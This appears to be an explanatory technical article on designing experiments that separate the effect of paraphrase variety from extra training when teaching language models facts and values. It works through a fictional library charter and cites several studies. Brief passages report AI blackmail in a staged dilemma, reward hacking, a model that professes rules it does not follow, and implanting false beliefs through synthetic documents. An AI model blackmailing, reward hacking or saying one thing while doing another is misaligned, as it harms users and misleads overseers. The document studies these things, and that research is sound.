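# Separating diversity from quantity in experiments on how language models acquire knowledge and values

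## What a comparison of paraphrases and copies is meant to show

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and it learns most of what it knows by training on very large collections of writing. Developers sometimes want to add knowledge, such as the contents of a new law or a description of how the model should behave, but often have little text on the subject. They can train on the same text many times, or have another model reword it and train on the rewordings. Experimenters often report that rewording works better. A comparison of paraphrases and copies is meant to test whether this is true and whether the variety of wording is the reason. However, a training set with more wordings usually also contains more text, which helps for reasons unrelated to variety.

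### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 500 tokens of English make a little under 400 words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The loss measures how far the predictions still fall short. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, use the standard definition, which adds up a penalty for every token in the training documents. For a single document of N tokens it comes to

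$$\text{loss} = -\left[\ln p(x_1) + \ln p(x_2 \mid x_1) + \dots + \ln p(x_N \mid x_1, \dots, x_{N-1})\right]$$

where $x_k$ is the k-th token and p is the probability that the model, with its current weights, assigns to that token given the ones before it. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to facts or values. A model lowers its loss on a text by predicting the words, and whether it picks up the content along the way is an empirical matter.

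Training software handles texts in groups called batches. For each batch, it computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss, then moves the weights a little that way. Each such update is an optimiser step. The learning rate sets how large the move is and normally follows a schedule, rising to a peak during a short warm-up and then declining. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

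Training for several epochs on a small text risks overfitting, where the model gets better at the exact training text and worse at other text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained a model of 336 million weights on the same 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text for 32 epochs. Loss on text outside the training set reached its minimum, 4.89 per token, just before the fifth epoch, and then rose to 7.61. This means the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token fell from about 1 in 130 to about 1 in 2,000. This is a single run on a small model, but it shows why ten copies of a text are not a neutral baseline. Training on copies can make the model worse, so paraphrases may produce better results only because they do less harm.

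Most models are first trained at length on general text, a stage called pretraining. Continued pretraining then trains the model on a new body of text with the same objective, predicting the next token. Developers call this midtraining if it comes before the model's training on conversations and tasks. They usually mix in general text, called replay data, so that the model doesn't see only the target material.

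Synthetic document finetuning is a version of this in which a language model writes the new text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A model then generated document types and ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without the web texts and a masked tag at the start of each document, the trained model tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. A more recent recipe, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), uses 10,000 documents per fact and a single epoch.

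### The causal question

Comparing paraphrases with copies is meant to test whether varied wording changes what a model recalls, what it can infer, and how it behaves. Two models are trained on the same content equally often, one always in the same words and the other in new words each time.

A paraphrase here is a rewording with the same content as its source, meaning that it keeps every statement and adds none. An auxiliary view rewrites the knowledge in another genre, such as the textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer entries that Lee and colleagues generated from scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. An exposure is one presentation of a given statement during training, in any wording. The causal question concerns paraphrases compared with copies at equal exposure. Auxiliary views may well teach more, but they can also explain and connect things that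 the source left unexplained, so better results from them are weaker evidence about the effect of wording.

Recall and inference need separate tests because a model can recall a fact without being able to reason from it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A recall question asks about the metal's phase behaviour, and an inference question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The team graded each answer twice. The strict grade required the right conclusion, while the lenient grade accepted any answer that contained the relevant fact. After training on one statement in two fixed formats, lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage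 points, so the models could often recite the fact in reply to a question they could not answer. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points.

The varied examples included questions, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge, and some rehearsed the kind of reasoning that the test required, so this result does not prove that wording matters. O'Neill and colleagues extended the repeated-statement training to 192 steps, which produced no consistent improvement on the harder questions. More persuasively, they also trained on 24 varied prompts that asked only for recall or restatement, with no worked applications, and the gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Variety of some kind seems to help a model use a fact, though a varied set of questions is not the same as a paraphrased document.

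A plausible mechanism is that once a model can predict a passage from its exact word sequence, the loss is close to zero and further copies give the optimiser little to correct. A paraphrase changes the word sequence, so only the content still helps the model predict the next word. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In small-batch training of a 7-billion-weight model, copies improved inference for about 20 exposures and then made it sharply worse, whereas rotating through the original and nine paraphrases kept improving it until about 40.

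Comparing paraphrases with copies helps developers decide whether paraphrases are worth paying for. Copies cost nothing to make. Paraphrases take computing time, and somebody has to check them because any rewording can introduce errors. If ten copies work as well as ten paraphrases, the rewriting and checking are a waste.

### Learning a fact and acquiring a value

Much of the recent interest in the question comes from texts that describe how a model should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's account of the character it wants Claude to have. In one experiment, training on such documents together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut a model's blackmail rate in a staged dilemma from 65% to 19%.

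OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* sets out one hypothesis for why documents might change a model's behavior. It proposes that models form expectations about how AIs behave from their training text, including stories of AIs that turn on people, and may then behave as they expect AIs to. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues give preliminary evidence that descriptions of a behavior can affect whether a model engages in it. They found that training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack (collect credit for a task by illegitimate means), without demonstrating it, could raise or lower the rate at which a model did so.

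A factual question has a right answer, and a model that gives it in varied circumstances has learned the fact in most senses that matter. Even for facts, Slocum and colleagues test more than repetition: whether the model uses the implanted fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles the activity that true statements produce.

The gap is wider for values, because a model can state a rule, endorse it and still act against it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) produced such a model in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They midtrained a large model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter that tells AI dispatchers how to assign trading crews fairly. They then finetuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted,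 the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the finetuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew, the resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, the two models knew the clauses about equally well and professed about the same preference for rules over profit.

Kutasov and colleagues are more hopeful about the connection. Across their experimental models, factual recall of the constitution correlated strongly with answers to open-ended questions about values, and those answers correlated with behaviour in the blackmail test. But the models had trained on very different numbers of tokens. If more text improves recall and conduct separately, the scores will rise together whether or not one depends on the other. The same study found that a model's answer to "what does Claude think" differed from its answer to "what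 do you think", even after training on good examples of answers to the second question.

The measured effect of training also depends on how far the test is from the training material. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models finetuned on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the training topics, yet still behaved differently on a later task that tested gender bias. An experiment on paraphrases could therefore correctly find that varied wording helps a model recite a rule but does not help it obey the rule.

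### A charter in 400 documents

The Ellory Charter is a fictional set of nine articles that a federation of lending libraries adopted in 2031 for the AI assistants that run its catalogues. Article 4 requires an assistant that finds a mistake in its own earlier work to report it before going on, even if nobody would have noticed. The charter's date is only a fact, while Article 4 is both a fact about the charter and a value that a model might adopt. In this example, an experimenter has 400 source documents that discuss the charter (news items, minutes, letters, commentary), each 500 tokens long, for a total of 200,000 tokens. Forty of them state Article 4.

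The naive experiment has two arms, or training conditions. One model trains once on the originals. Another, identical at the start, trains once on the originals plus nine paraphrases of each. The second model does better on every test, and the experimenter concludes that diverse wording helps models learn. Here is what differed, assuming paraphrases of the same length as their sources, batches of 16 documents and a warm-up of 20 steps:

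| | Originals once | Originals plus nine paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 400 | 4,000 |
| Total tokens | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Unique tokens | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Exposures to Article 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Optimiser steps | 25 | 250 |
| Share of the run spent in warm-up | 80% | 8% |
| Writer | Original authors | Original authors and a paraphrasing model |
| Meaning | As in the sources | As in the sources, plus any errors of the paraphraser |

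Under this schedule, the first model spends nearly its whole run below the peak learning rate and stops five steps after reaching it. If the rate rises and falls linearly, its sum over all steps is ten times as large for the second model, so that model's weights can move much further from where they began. If the experimenter also mixes in one general document as replay data for every charter document, the second model gets ten times as much general text too. The paraphrases may also be clearer than the originals, or may soften "must report" to "should consider reporting" in a few hundred places.

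Some notation separates the main strands. Let Y(r, w) be the average test score after training has presented every document r times in w different wordings. The naive experiment measures

$$Y(10,10) - Y(1,1) = \underbrace{[Y(10,10) - Y(10,1)]}_{\text{diversity}} + \underbrace{[Y(10,1) - Y(1,1)]}_{\text{quantity}}$$

and the causal question concerns the diversity term alone. Say the first model answers 30% of the questions correctly and the second 60%. Ten plain copies might have reached 58%, which would leave 2 points for diversity, or 35%, which would leave 25. The naive experiment is equally compatible with both, because nobody ran the ten copies.

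Adding repeated copies as a control is a large improvement, but the diversity term still includes whatever the paraphraser did besides varying the words. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, shows how much that can be. The developers tested an early version of the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Training for ten epochs on the raw encyclopedia text gave an accuracy of 23.76%, ten epochs on a single rephrasing gave 27.39%, and ten different rephrasings, each used once, gave 28.94%. The single rephrasing had no more variety of wording than the raw text, so 3.63 points of the total 5.18-point gain, about 70%, must have come from something else about the rewriting, perhaps its style or clarity. Variety accounts for at most the remaining 1.55 points, and a difference of that size could be partly chance.

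Better-designed experiments have not settled the matter either. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Accuracy on later questions rose from 9.7% with one entry per person to 96.6% with five reworded and reordered entries. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into a model's pretraining ten times each. Exact copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on reworded tests, but those gains faded faster, to about the level that paraphrases reached.

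## Deciding what to hold fixed and which arms to run

A claim that paraphrases beat copies is hard to interpret without knowing which training run they were compared with. Suppose a model trains on the Ellory Charter documents plus nine paraphrases of each and then answers 60% of the test questions correctly. The experimenter can compare that score with the score of a model that trained on the originals once, on the originals ten times, on a single paraphrase ten times, or on the same amount of new text. The model trained on paraphrases may outscore only some of these models.

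### Two baselines for repeated text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, distinguish two baselines for a run that repeats its data. Let U be the number of unique tokens, meaning the tokens in the distinct texts, and let R be the number of times training goes through them. The total number of tokens processed is then

$$D = R \times U$$

The data-matched baseline trains once on the same U tokens, to test whether the extra passes helped. The compute-matched baseline trains once on D tokens of new text. Comparing against it measures how much is lost by repeating text instead of adding more. For ten passes over the 400 charter documents, U is 200,000 and D is 2,000,000, so the data-matched baseline trains once on those 400 documents and the compute-matched baseline trains once on 4,000 different documents.

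Chai and Xiong's results show why an experimenter needs both. A model of 59 million weights that made two passes over 25 billion tokens ended with a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte on new text. One pass over 50 billion different tokens gave 1.0296, so repetition barely raised the loss. Heavier repetition sometimes did more harm. In their main grid of small models, 21 of the 80 repeated runs with a measured data-matched baseline ended with a higher loss than that baseline, so stopping after one pass would have produced a better model. Seventeen of those 21 runs had made sixteen passes, and the other four had made eight. Only the data-matched baseline can show whether ten copies of the charter documents do similar damage.

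The choice of what to hold fixed can reverse a trend. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million weights to about 4 for one of 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 on web text at every size. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, kept the total tokens per weight constant and found that larger models did best with slightly more repeats of specialist text. These findings are compatible, because a larger model has less unique text per weight only in the first design. Training two sizes of model on the same 400 charter documents uses that first design. Paraphrases might then seem to help the larger model more than the smaller one simply because the copies harm it more.

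In pretraining research, the compute-matched baseline usually serves as a ceiling. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, trained a model of 3 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. One arm repeated 10 billion tokens of web text twenty times, another combined the same web text with synthetic documents derived from it, and a third, which they call an oracle, had access to as much unique text as possible. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, express a similar comparison as a single number:

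$$\text{recovery ratio} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{repetition}}{\text{new text} - \text{repetition}}$$

If repetition scores 40%, new text 50% and rewritten text 46%, the rewriting has recovered 60% of what the repetition lost.

New text is not a strict ceiling, however. Models with 1.1 and 2 billion weights performed better when trained on Yu and Xiong's rewritten data than on new web text, which puts the ratio above 100%. That gain can't all be attributed to varied wording, because Yu and Xiong had trained their rewriting models to produce good prose and to target material the model being trained had not yet learned, and the rewrites also removed debris left over from web scraping. Yu and Xiong say that the comparison with new text is not like for like.

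For the charter, the compute-matched baseline is closer to a floor. No further charter documents exist, so the 4,000 new documents have to be about other things, and a model can't learn the charter's date from them. It may still score above zero on a test of behaviour. In their experiment with the fictional dispatchers' charter, Baines and colleagues included a control midtrained on an equal number of unrelated tokens. After finetuning on examples that covered five of the seven clauses, the control versions of their two larger models complied with the other two clauses 19% and 26% of the time, respectively. The versions midtrained on charter documents complied 53% and 37% of the time. Without the control, a reader might credit the documents with all of the first model's 53% instead of 34 percentage points.

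### Matching compute and matching information

In a matched-compute design, all arms use the same model, total tokens, optimiser steps and learning-rate schedule. This design suits a developer who has a fixed amount of compute and wants to know which data to train on. Slocum and colleagues used it to find out how many synthetic documents they needed, varying the number of distinct documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. For their more plausible false facts, far fewer documents worked just as well. For one of the least plausible, cutting the number from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the model's belief, as measured by open-ended questions, from 80% to 50%.

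That is useful to know before paying for documents, but it doesn't explain the difference. The other 38,000 documents added new settings, characters and supporting details as well as new wording, and keeping compute equal doesn't control for what the texts contain.

In a matched-information design, all arms state the same propositions equally often and differ only in wording. If the arms also get the same training, a difference in results can be attributed to the wording, so this is the design to use for testing whether wording has a causal effect. It is less useful to a developer, who has no reason to avoid adding information and might get better results from a textbook chapter than from a tenth paraphrase. The design also depends on the paraphrases stating the same propositions, which someone has to check.

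The two designs require different arms when the paraphrases and their sources differ in length. If the paraphrases are 20% longer than their sources, one original plus nine paraphrases of each document comes to 2.36 million tokens instead of 2 million. Trimming the arm to 2 million tokens would leave about 8.5 exposures to each statement instead of 10. When the paraphrases are as long as the sources, one comparison satisfies both designs, and the charter experiment aims for this.

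Even then, unique tokens have to differ. Suppose an arm uses K source documents of ℓ tokens each, writes each in w wordings, and shows every wording m times. Let X be the number of exposures to a statement that occurs in one source document. Then

$$U = K\ell w, \qquad D = K\ell wm, \qquad X = wm$$

and therefore D = KℓX. Two arms with equal total tokens and equal exposures must have the same Kℓ. If their unique tokens are equal as well, they must have the same w, which means the same number of wordings, and there is nothing left to compare. An experimenter who wants to vary the wording has to let unique tokens vary with it.

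Forcing unique tokens to match would change which statements appear and how often. The varied arm could use only 40 of the 400 source documents, in ten wordings each, with each wording shown ten times. That gives 200,000 unique tokens and 2 million in total, the same as ten copies of all the originals. But each statement in those 40 documents would appear 100 times instead of ten, and the statements in the other 360 wouldn't appear at all. Adding unrelated text to balance the totals for the whole run doesn't solve the problem either, since one arm would then have to repeat its unrelated text instead of its charter text.

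The same accounting applies whenever a run mixes target text with general text. Li and colleagues fixed the total amount of training text for each model, repeated a set of specialist documents one to seven times, and filled the remainder with web text that appeared once. When the unique specialist text made up 10% of the total, one pass left 90% of the run for web text and seven passes left 30%. Their design shows a developer how often to repeat the specialist text in such a mixture, but it can't isolate the effect of repetition because each extra pass also displaces web text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the repeated share at 10% of all tokens and varies only how that share is made up, for example from a small pool repeated many times or a larger pool repeated fewer times. This keeps the amount of ordinary text constant while the number of unique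 tokens changes.

### What kind of diversity

Experimenters use "diversity" for several properties of a training set. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) follows Andy Stirling's work on diversity in science and economics and divides it into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). A document and nine paraphrases that only swap synonyms have plenty of variety in this sense but very little disparity, which reporting "ten versions per document" would not show.

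For experiments on learning, it matters even more what the versions are allowed to change. Here are five levels, with Article 4 of the charter as the example:

| Level | Example | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "An assistant must disclose an error in its earlier work before continuing, even one that would have escaped notice." | None, if the paraphrase is faithful |
| Document type | A librarian's letter tells a colleague about the rule. | Incidental details, such as who is writing and when |
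| Auxiliary view | A question-and-answer entry explains whether the rule covers trivial mistakes. | Often, in connections that the source left to the reader |
| Added reasons | An essay argues that unreported errors spread from one library's catalogue to another's. | A justification for the rule |
| Added examples | A story shows an assistant reporting a wrong shelf mark it assigned a week earlier. | A demonstration of the behaviour |

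Only the first level fits a matched-information design without further work. Changing the document type can fit if the details it adds are irrelevant to the test. Adding reasons and examples fits only if the copies arm includes the same ones.

Rephrasing can add claims that nobody asked for. The blog post *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* illustrates rephrasing with the sentence "The new restaurant serves authentic Italian cuisine made with imported ingredients." In a version for food lovers, the ingredients come from the Mediterranean. In a local reviewer's version, they are shipped from Italy, and the reviewer hints that other restaurants only claim to be Italian. None of these details are in the original, and the food lovers' version drops the word "new". Such additions are hard to avoid when rephrasing changes the perspective, because a text needs to express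 opinions to sound like a review.

Many published comparisons mix the levels. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compares repeated text with paraphrases, but its paraphrasing model wrote questions, FAQs, tables, and mathematical or encyclopedic text, so a difference between those arms could come from the formats. The rewriting method in *SPA* (2026) goes further by dividing the synthetic text equally among seven prompts based on strategies for human learning, grouped under concept learning, critical thinking and generative learning. That may be a good way to teach a model, but an experiment that uses it tests much more than wording.

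Slocum and colleagues varied diversity at a fixed size of 40,000 documents by changing the number of distinct prompts that generated them. The lowest setting produced paraphrases of the description of the false world, and higher settings produced increasingly varied documents. As diversity increased, scores on direct questions hardly changed, but scores rose considerably on tests of how well the false fact had spread into the model's other knowledge. This is good evidence that something about varied documents helps with generalisation, but not that paraphrases do, since they were the low end of the scale.

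Lee and colleagues separate the levels more carefully. They treat paraphrases as variation within a single view and compare them with auxiliary views at equal token counts. In one version, with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on multiple-choice inference questions was 43.5% for repeated sources, 44.8% for the source with nine paraphrases, and 49.2% for auxiliary views alone. If we called both kinds of variation "diversity", we would credit rewording with a gain that came mostly from the explanation in the auxiliary views.

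Lee and colleagues also checked whether the auxiliary views revealed the answers, and found that they contained the answer phrases less often than the sources did. This rules out the simplest kind of leak, but counting phrases doesn't detect whether a view helps by connecting premises that the source states separately. One of their sample questions concerns a paper on training models from human preferences, and asks which computationally demanding quantity the paper's new formula makes it unnecessary to estimate. The source states in one place that the quantity takes a lot of compute to estimate and in another that it cancels out. The sample textbook version states in a single sentence that the quantity that caused the difficulty is now irrelevant, so a model trained on that version has less to infer.

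An experimenter can find out what one level contributes by replacing it with the same amount of text from another level. Baines and colleagues tested the contribution of examples this way. They removed the documents that demonstrated the two clauses missing from finetuning, and replaced them with the same number of tokens describing how models follow those clauses. The benefit of midtraining on those clauses shrank in both of the models they tested. If they had only deleted the demonstrations, the result could have been due to less training on the clauses.

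### The arms for the charter

The charter experiment varies wording only. It has five arms, each starting from the same model:

| Arm | Unique tokens | Total tokens | Exposures to Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals once | 200,000 | 200,000 | 40 |
| Original ten times | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 400 |
| One paraphrase ten times | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 400 |
| Original plus nine paraphrases, once each | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 400 |
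| 4,000 unrelated new documents | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |

Training on the originals ten times instead of once shows the effect of extra training on the same text. Replacing the original with one paraphrase, still repeated ten times, shows the effect of rewriting, which comes from the paraphrasing model's style, clarity and errors. Replacing the repeated paraphrase with the original plus nine paraphrases shows the effect of variety, after a small correction explained below. Comparing the original repeated ten times with the unrelated documents shows the effect of the charter's content at equal compute.

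Suppose a model scores 30% after training on each original once, 45% after training on each original ten times, 53% after training on one paraphrase of each ten times, and 60% after training on each original plus nine paraphrases. The naive comparison from the previous section would attribute all 30 points of improvement to diverse wording. With the two middle arms, we can attribute 15 of those points to extra training, 8 to rewriting and about 7 to variety.

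The correction arises because a tenth of the varied arm is still in the original wording, whereas the repeated-paraphrase arm is entirely rewritten. If the benefit of rewriting is proportional to the share of rewritten text, the varied arm receives only nine tenths of it, and

$$\text{variety} = (\text{varied} - \text{one paraphrase}) + 0.1 \times (\text{one paraphrase} - \text{original ten times})$$

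In the example this comes to 7 + 0.8 = 7.8 points. An experimenter can avoid assuming proportionality by writing a tenth paraphrase and leaving the original out of the varied arm.

Which paraphrase is repeated also matters. If the experimenter always repeats the first one, and the paraphrasing model's first attempt tends to stay closest to the source, the two arms differ in quality as well as variety. Picking one of the nine at random for each of the 400 documents is better, because the repeated texts are then a fair sample of the texts in the varied arm.

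The order of the texts also needs to be controlled. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same data, repeated the same number of times, and changed only the order. Repeating each block of text many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with returning to it once per pass. If the copies of a charter document follow one another while its paraphrases are scattered through the run, the copies will do worse for a reason unrelated to wording. In both arms, each pass should therefore contain one version of every document.

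"Extra training" still combines more exposures to each statement with more optimiser steps, since the arm that repeats the originals ten times has ten times as many of both as the arm that trains on them once. A sixth arm can separate the two by training on the 400 originals once, mixed with 3,600 unrelated documents, for the same 2 million tokens as the longer arms. Comparing it with the arm that trains only on the originals, once each, shows what a longer run does without more exposures. Comparing it with the arm that repeats them ten times shows what the further exposures add when they replace unrelated text. The sixth arm is worth running if the experimenter wants to explain the effect of repetition, but unnecessary if they only care about wording.

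A budget for only three runs is best spent on the original text repeated ten times, one paraphrase repeated ten times, and the varied arm. These runs separate the effect of variety from the effect of rewriting, but they can't show whether repetition helped or harmed.

### The same three arms in Kimi K2

The rephrasing experiment in *Kimi K2* has almost exactly this form. Of the 5.18 points gained on SimpleQA, 3.63 came from rewriting and 1.55 from variety. The varied arm used ten rephrasings and no raw text, so these figures need no correction for leftover originals.

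The variety part reflects style and perspective as well as wording, because the developers prompted the rewriting model to vary all of these. That takes the texts past the first level in the table above. The developers checked each rewritten passage against its source, which makes large additions less likely, but small ones like the restaurant one could still get through. The report also doesn't say whether the single rephrasing drew on the same mix of styles as the ten. If it used a plainer style than average, some of the 1.55 points come from style.

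For the rewriting part, the report gives no token counts for the three arms. If the rephrasings were longer than the raw articles, both rephrased arms had more training than the raw arm, and the 3.63 points include the effect of that extra training. This matters less when comparing the two rephrased arms, because texts from the same rewriting process should have similar lengths. The report gives no repeated runs or error bars for either part, and the test used an early checkpoint of the model.

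The split also depends on the order of the steps. The developers measured the benefit of rewriting in text that didn't vary, and the benefit of variety in model-written text. Variety might help more or less in human-written text. Testing that would require a fourth arm with ten human-written versions of every article, which hardly exist for an encyclopedia. An experimenter using 400 short documents about an invented charter could pay people to write the versions, at least for a sample of the documents.

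Kimi K2 has no arm that trained on the raw text once. Repeating the same texts for ten epochs may have hurt performance, in which case some of the 1.55-point difference would come from the varied arm avoiding that damage. The developers say they rephrased each of their other large collections at most twice, so they never relied on tenfold variety at full scale.

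## Matching token counts and exposures

The charter experiment aims for paraphrases as long as their sources, but rewriting models rarely produce them. If the paraphrases are 600 tokens long instead of 500, the varied arm has 2.36 million tokens, 18% more than the copies arm's 2.0 million. The extra training could then explain a small advantage in the varied arm's score.

### How rewriting changes length

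Paraphrases can be longer or shorter than their sources, depending on the instructions and the text. Lee and colleagues had a model paraphrase their documents one paragraph at a time and told it to preserve equations, names and technical terms. The paraphrases averaged 6,180 tokens, 5.5% more than the sources' 5,858. Looser rewriting tends to shorten a text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) had a model rewrite web documents as encyclopedia articles of at most 1,024 tokens. The articles averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the web collection. In an experiment with paraphrases this short, the copies arm would train on more tokens, which could hide a real benefit of variety.

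Mean document length can mislead when a few documents are very long. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports a median of 764 tokens for raw web text and 695 for rewritten text, but the means are 1,451 and 719. Most of the gap between the means comes from a few very long web pages, the longest of which had 178,000 tokens, while no rewritten text exceeded 6,688.

The 5.5% in Lee and colleagues' data is misleading too. Paraphrases were 4.3% longer than their sources for computer science papers, 2.5% for medical case reports and 0.5% for legal opinions. The overall figure is higher than all of these because the computer science papers, by far the longest texts, have more paraphrases per document. Comparing each source with its own paraphrases is safer, as is counting tokens with the tokeniser of the model that will train on them.

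### What reaches the model

Truncation can change token counts again between the text files and the optimiser. Lee and colleagues trained with TRL, a Hugging Face software library whose trainers truncate long sequences by default, according to the company's *Reducing Memory Usage*. Suppose an experimenter sets the limit at 512 tokens. The charter originals pass through whole, but every 600-token paraphrase loses its last 88 tokens. The varied arm now has 2.04 million tokens, so a check of the totals would raise no concern, even though nine tenths of its documents have lost their endings. Any paraphrase that mentioned Article 4 only in those 88 tokens no longer mentions it.

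Packing causes a related problem. To avoid wasting space, training software usually puts several documents into one sequence, often by joining all the documents end to end and cutting the stream at fixed intervals. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text about a conference. If the cut falls between the conference's name and its location, the model can't learn from that text where the conference took place. Longer documents are more likely to be cut. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, a cut falls inside about 12% of 500-token documents and 15% of 600-token documents. The paper's alternative method splits only documents longer than a sequence, then fits the pieces together as tightly as possible. It needed at most 0.01% more sequences, and models trained this way scored 4.7% higher, in relative terms, on reading comprehension.

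Packing can also weaken the copies arm specifically. About eight charter documents fit in one sequence of 4,096 tokens. If two of them are copies of the same letter, the model can predict the second by looking back at the first, without having learned anything. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) warns of this for near-duplicates in general. The experimenter would count two exposures, though the model needed to learn from only one. The charter design mostly avoids this problem because each pass contains only one version of each document.

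Some tokens pass through the model without contributing to the loss. Padding, the filler that brings short sequences up to length, never contributes. In training on questions and answers, experimenters often exclude the question from the loss too, as O'Neill and colleagues did when they computed the loss only on answer tokens. Two arms can then process the same number of tokens while far more of them contribute to the loss in one arm than in the other. An experimenter who masks part of the text should report both the number of tokens processed and the number that contribute to the loss.

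A token's weight also depends on how the software averages the loss. Software commonly divides a batch's total loss by the number of loss-bearing tokens in it, so each token carries more weight in a batch with fewer of them, as *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) points out. Sixteen 500-token charter originals make a batch of 8,000 tokens and sixteen 600-token paraphrases make a batch of 9,600, so each paraphrase token gets 17% less weight. Dividing by the same constant in every batch removes the difference. The paper, which studies speech models, uses a constant divisor as a diagnostic and cautions that weights in the loss don't directly determine the size of an update, because the AdamW optimiser rescales its updates using earlier gradients.

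Replay data complicates the accounting further, because the share of target text in the mixture can matter as much as the amount. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with web text. When biographies made up 30% of the mixture, a model with 410 million weights answered almost no questions about the 1.28 million people correctly. At 40%, it answered about 80% correctly. At 20%, it still scored near zero after each biography had appeared about 200 times. Gu, Lyu and colleagues propose that a model with limited capacity uses it for whatever lowers the overall loss most, which favors general text over rare facts.

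Four hundred charter documents would take up little of a large model's capacity, so the charter experiment is probably nowhere near such a threshold. Near one, however, small differences can have large effects. When Gu and colleagues trained on a random 56.25% of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, accuracy was 39.81%. When they kept 62.5%, which made each biography about 10% rarer, accuracy fell back to nearly zero. Making the charter paraphrases 20% longer while holding the charter's share of the mixture fixed would make each statement more than 10% rarer.

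### Documents, tokens or exposures

An experimenter can match the arms by document, token or exposure. Matching by document means that each source appears ten times in every arm, regardless of wording. This is the easiest method to arrange, and it also roughly matches tokens and exposures when the paraphrases are faithful and about as long as their sources.

Matching by token suits a matched-compute design. It is also the practical choice for auxiliary views, because their exposures are hard to count. A blog post about a scientific paper may explain one result at length and omit the rest, so no particular number of posts equals one presentation of the paper.

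For the causal question about wording, exposures matter most. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes training OLMo 2, a family of open models, on new documents and comparing each with a similar document held out of training. Across 4,832 such pairs, a single exposure improved prediction by 0.0221 nats per token, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%. Further exposures can add a great deal. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which covers models that learn to retrieve web pages from memory, a model with 0.6 billion weights ranked the right answer first for 67.4% of its training pairs after 16 exposures to each, while a model with 14 billion weights did so for 64.3% after two.

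Matching tokens can leave exposures very unequal. Gu and colleagues compressed the key facts in real biographies into short entries giving a name, a birth date and an occupation. They added these to the ordinary biographies but kept the two together at 10% of the mixture. Adding entries equal to 10% of the original biographies' tokens roughly doubled how often each fact appeared, and the models learned about four times as many facts. A reader who looked only at token totals might have credited the whole gain to the new format.

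Exposures should be counted by statement, since paraphrasing a document can drop one of its statements. The varied charter arm has 40 originals and 360 paraphrases, all of which should state Article 4. If the paraphrasing model omits the article from 5% of the paraphrases, the total falls from 400 exposures to 382. If it tends to end with a summary, the total may rise instead. *Octen-WebGR* applies the same principle to web pages. In one comparison, every page gets 16 training samples, either two pairs shown eight times each or 16 different pairs shown once each.

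### Remedies and their side effects

Every way of closing the gap between 2.0 and 2.36 million tokens changes something else. The truncation figures in the table assume that Article 4 is equally likely to appear anywhere in a paraphrase.

| Remedy | Charter tokens, copies / varied | Exposures to Article 4, copies / varied | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0M / 2.36M | 400 / 400 | More training in the varied arm |
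| Limit length at generation | 2.0M / 2.0M | 400 / 400 or fewer | Lost details and qualifications |
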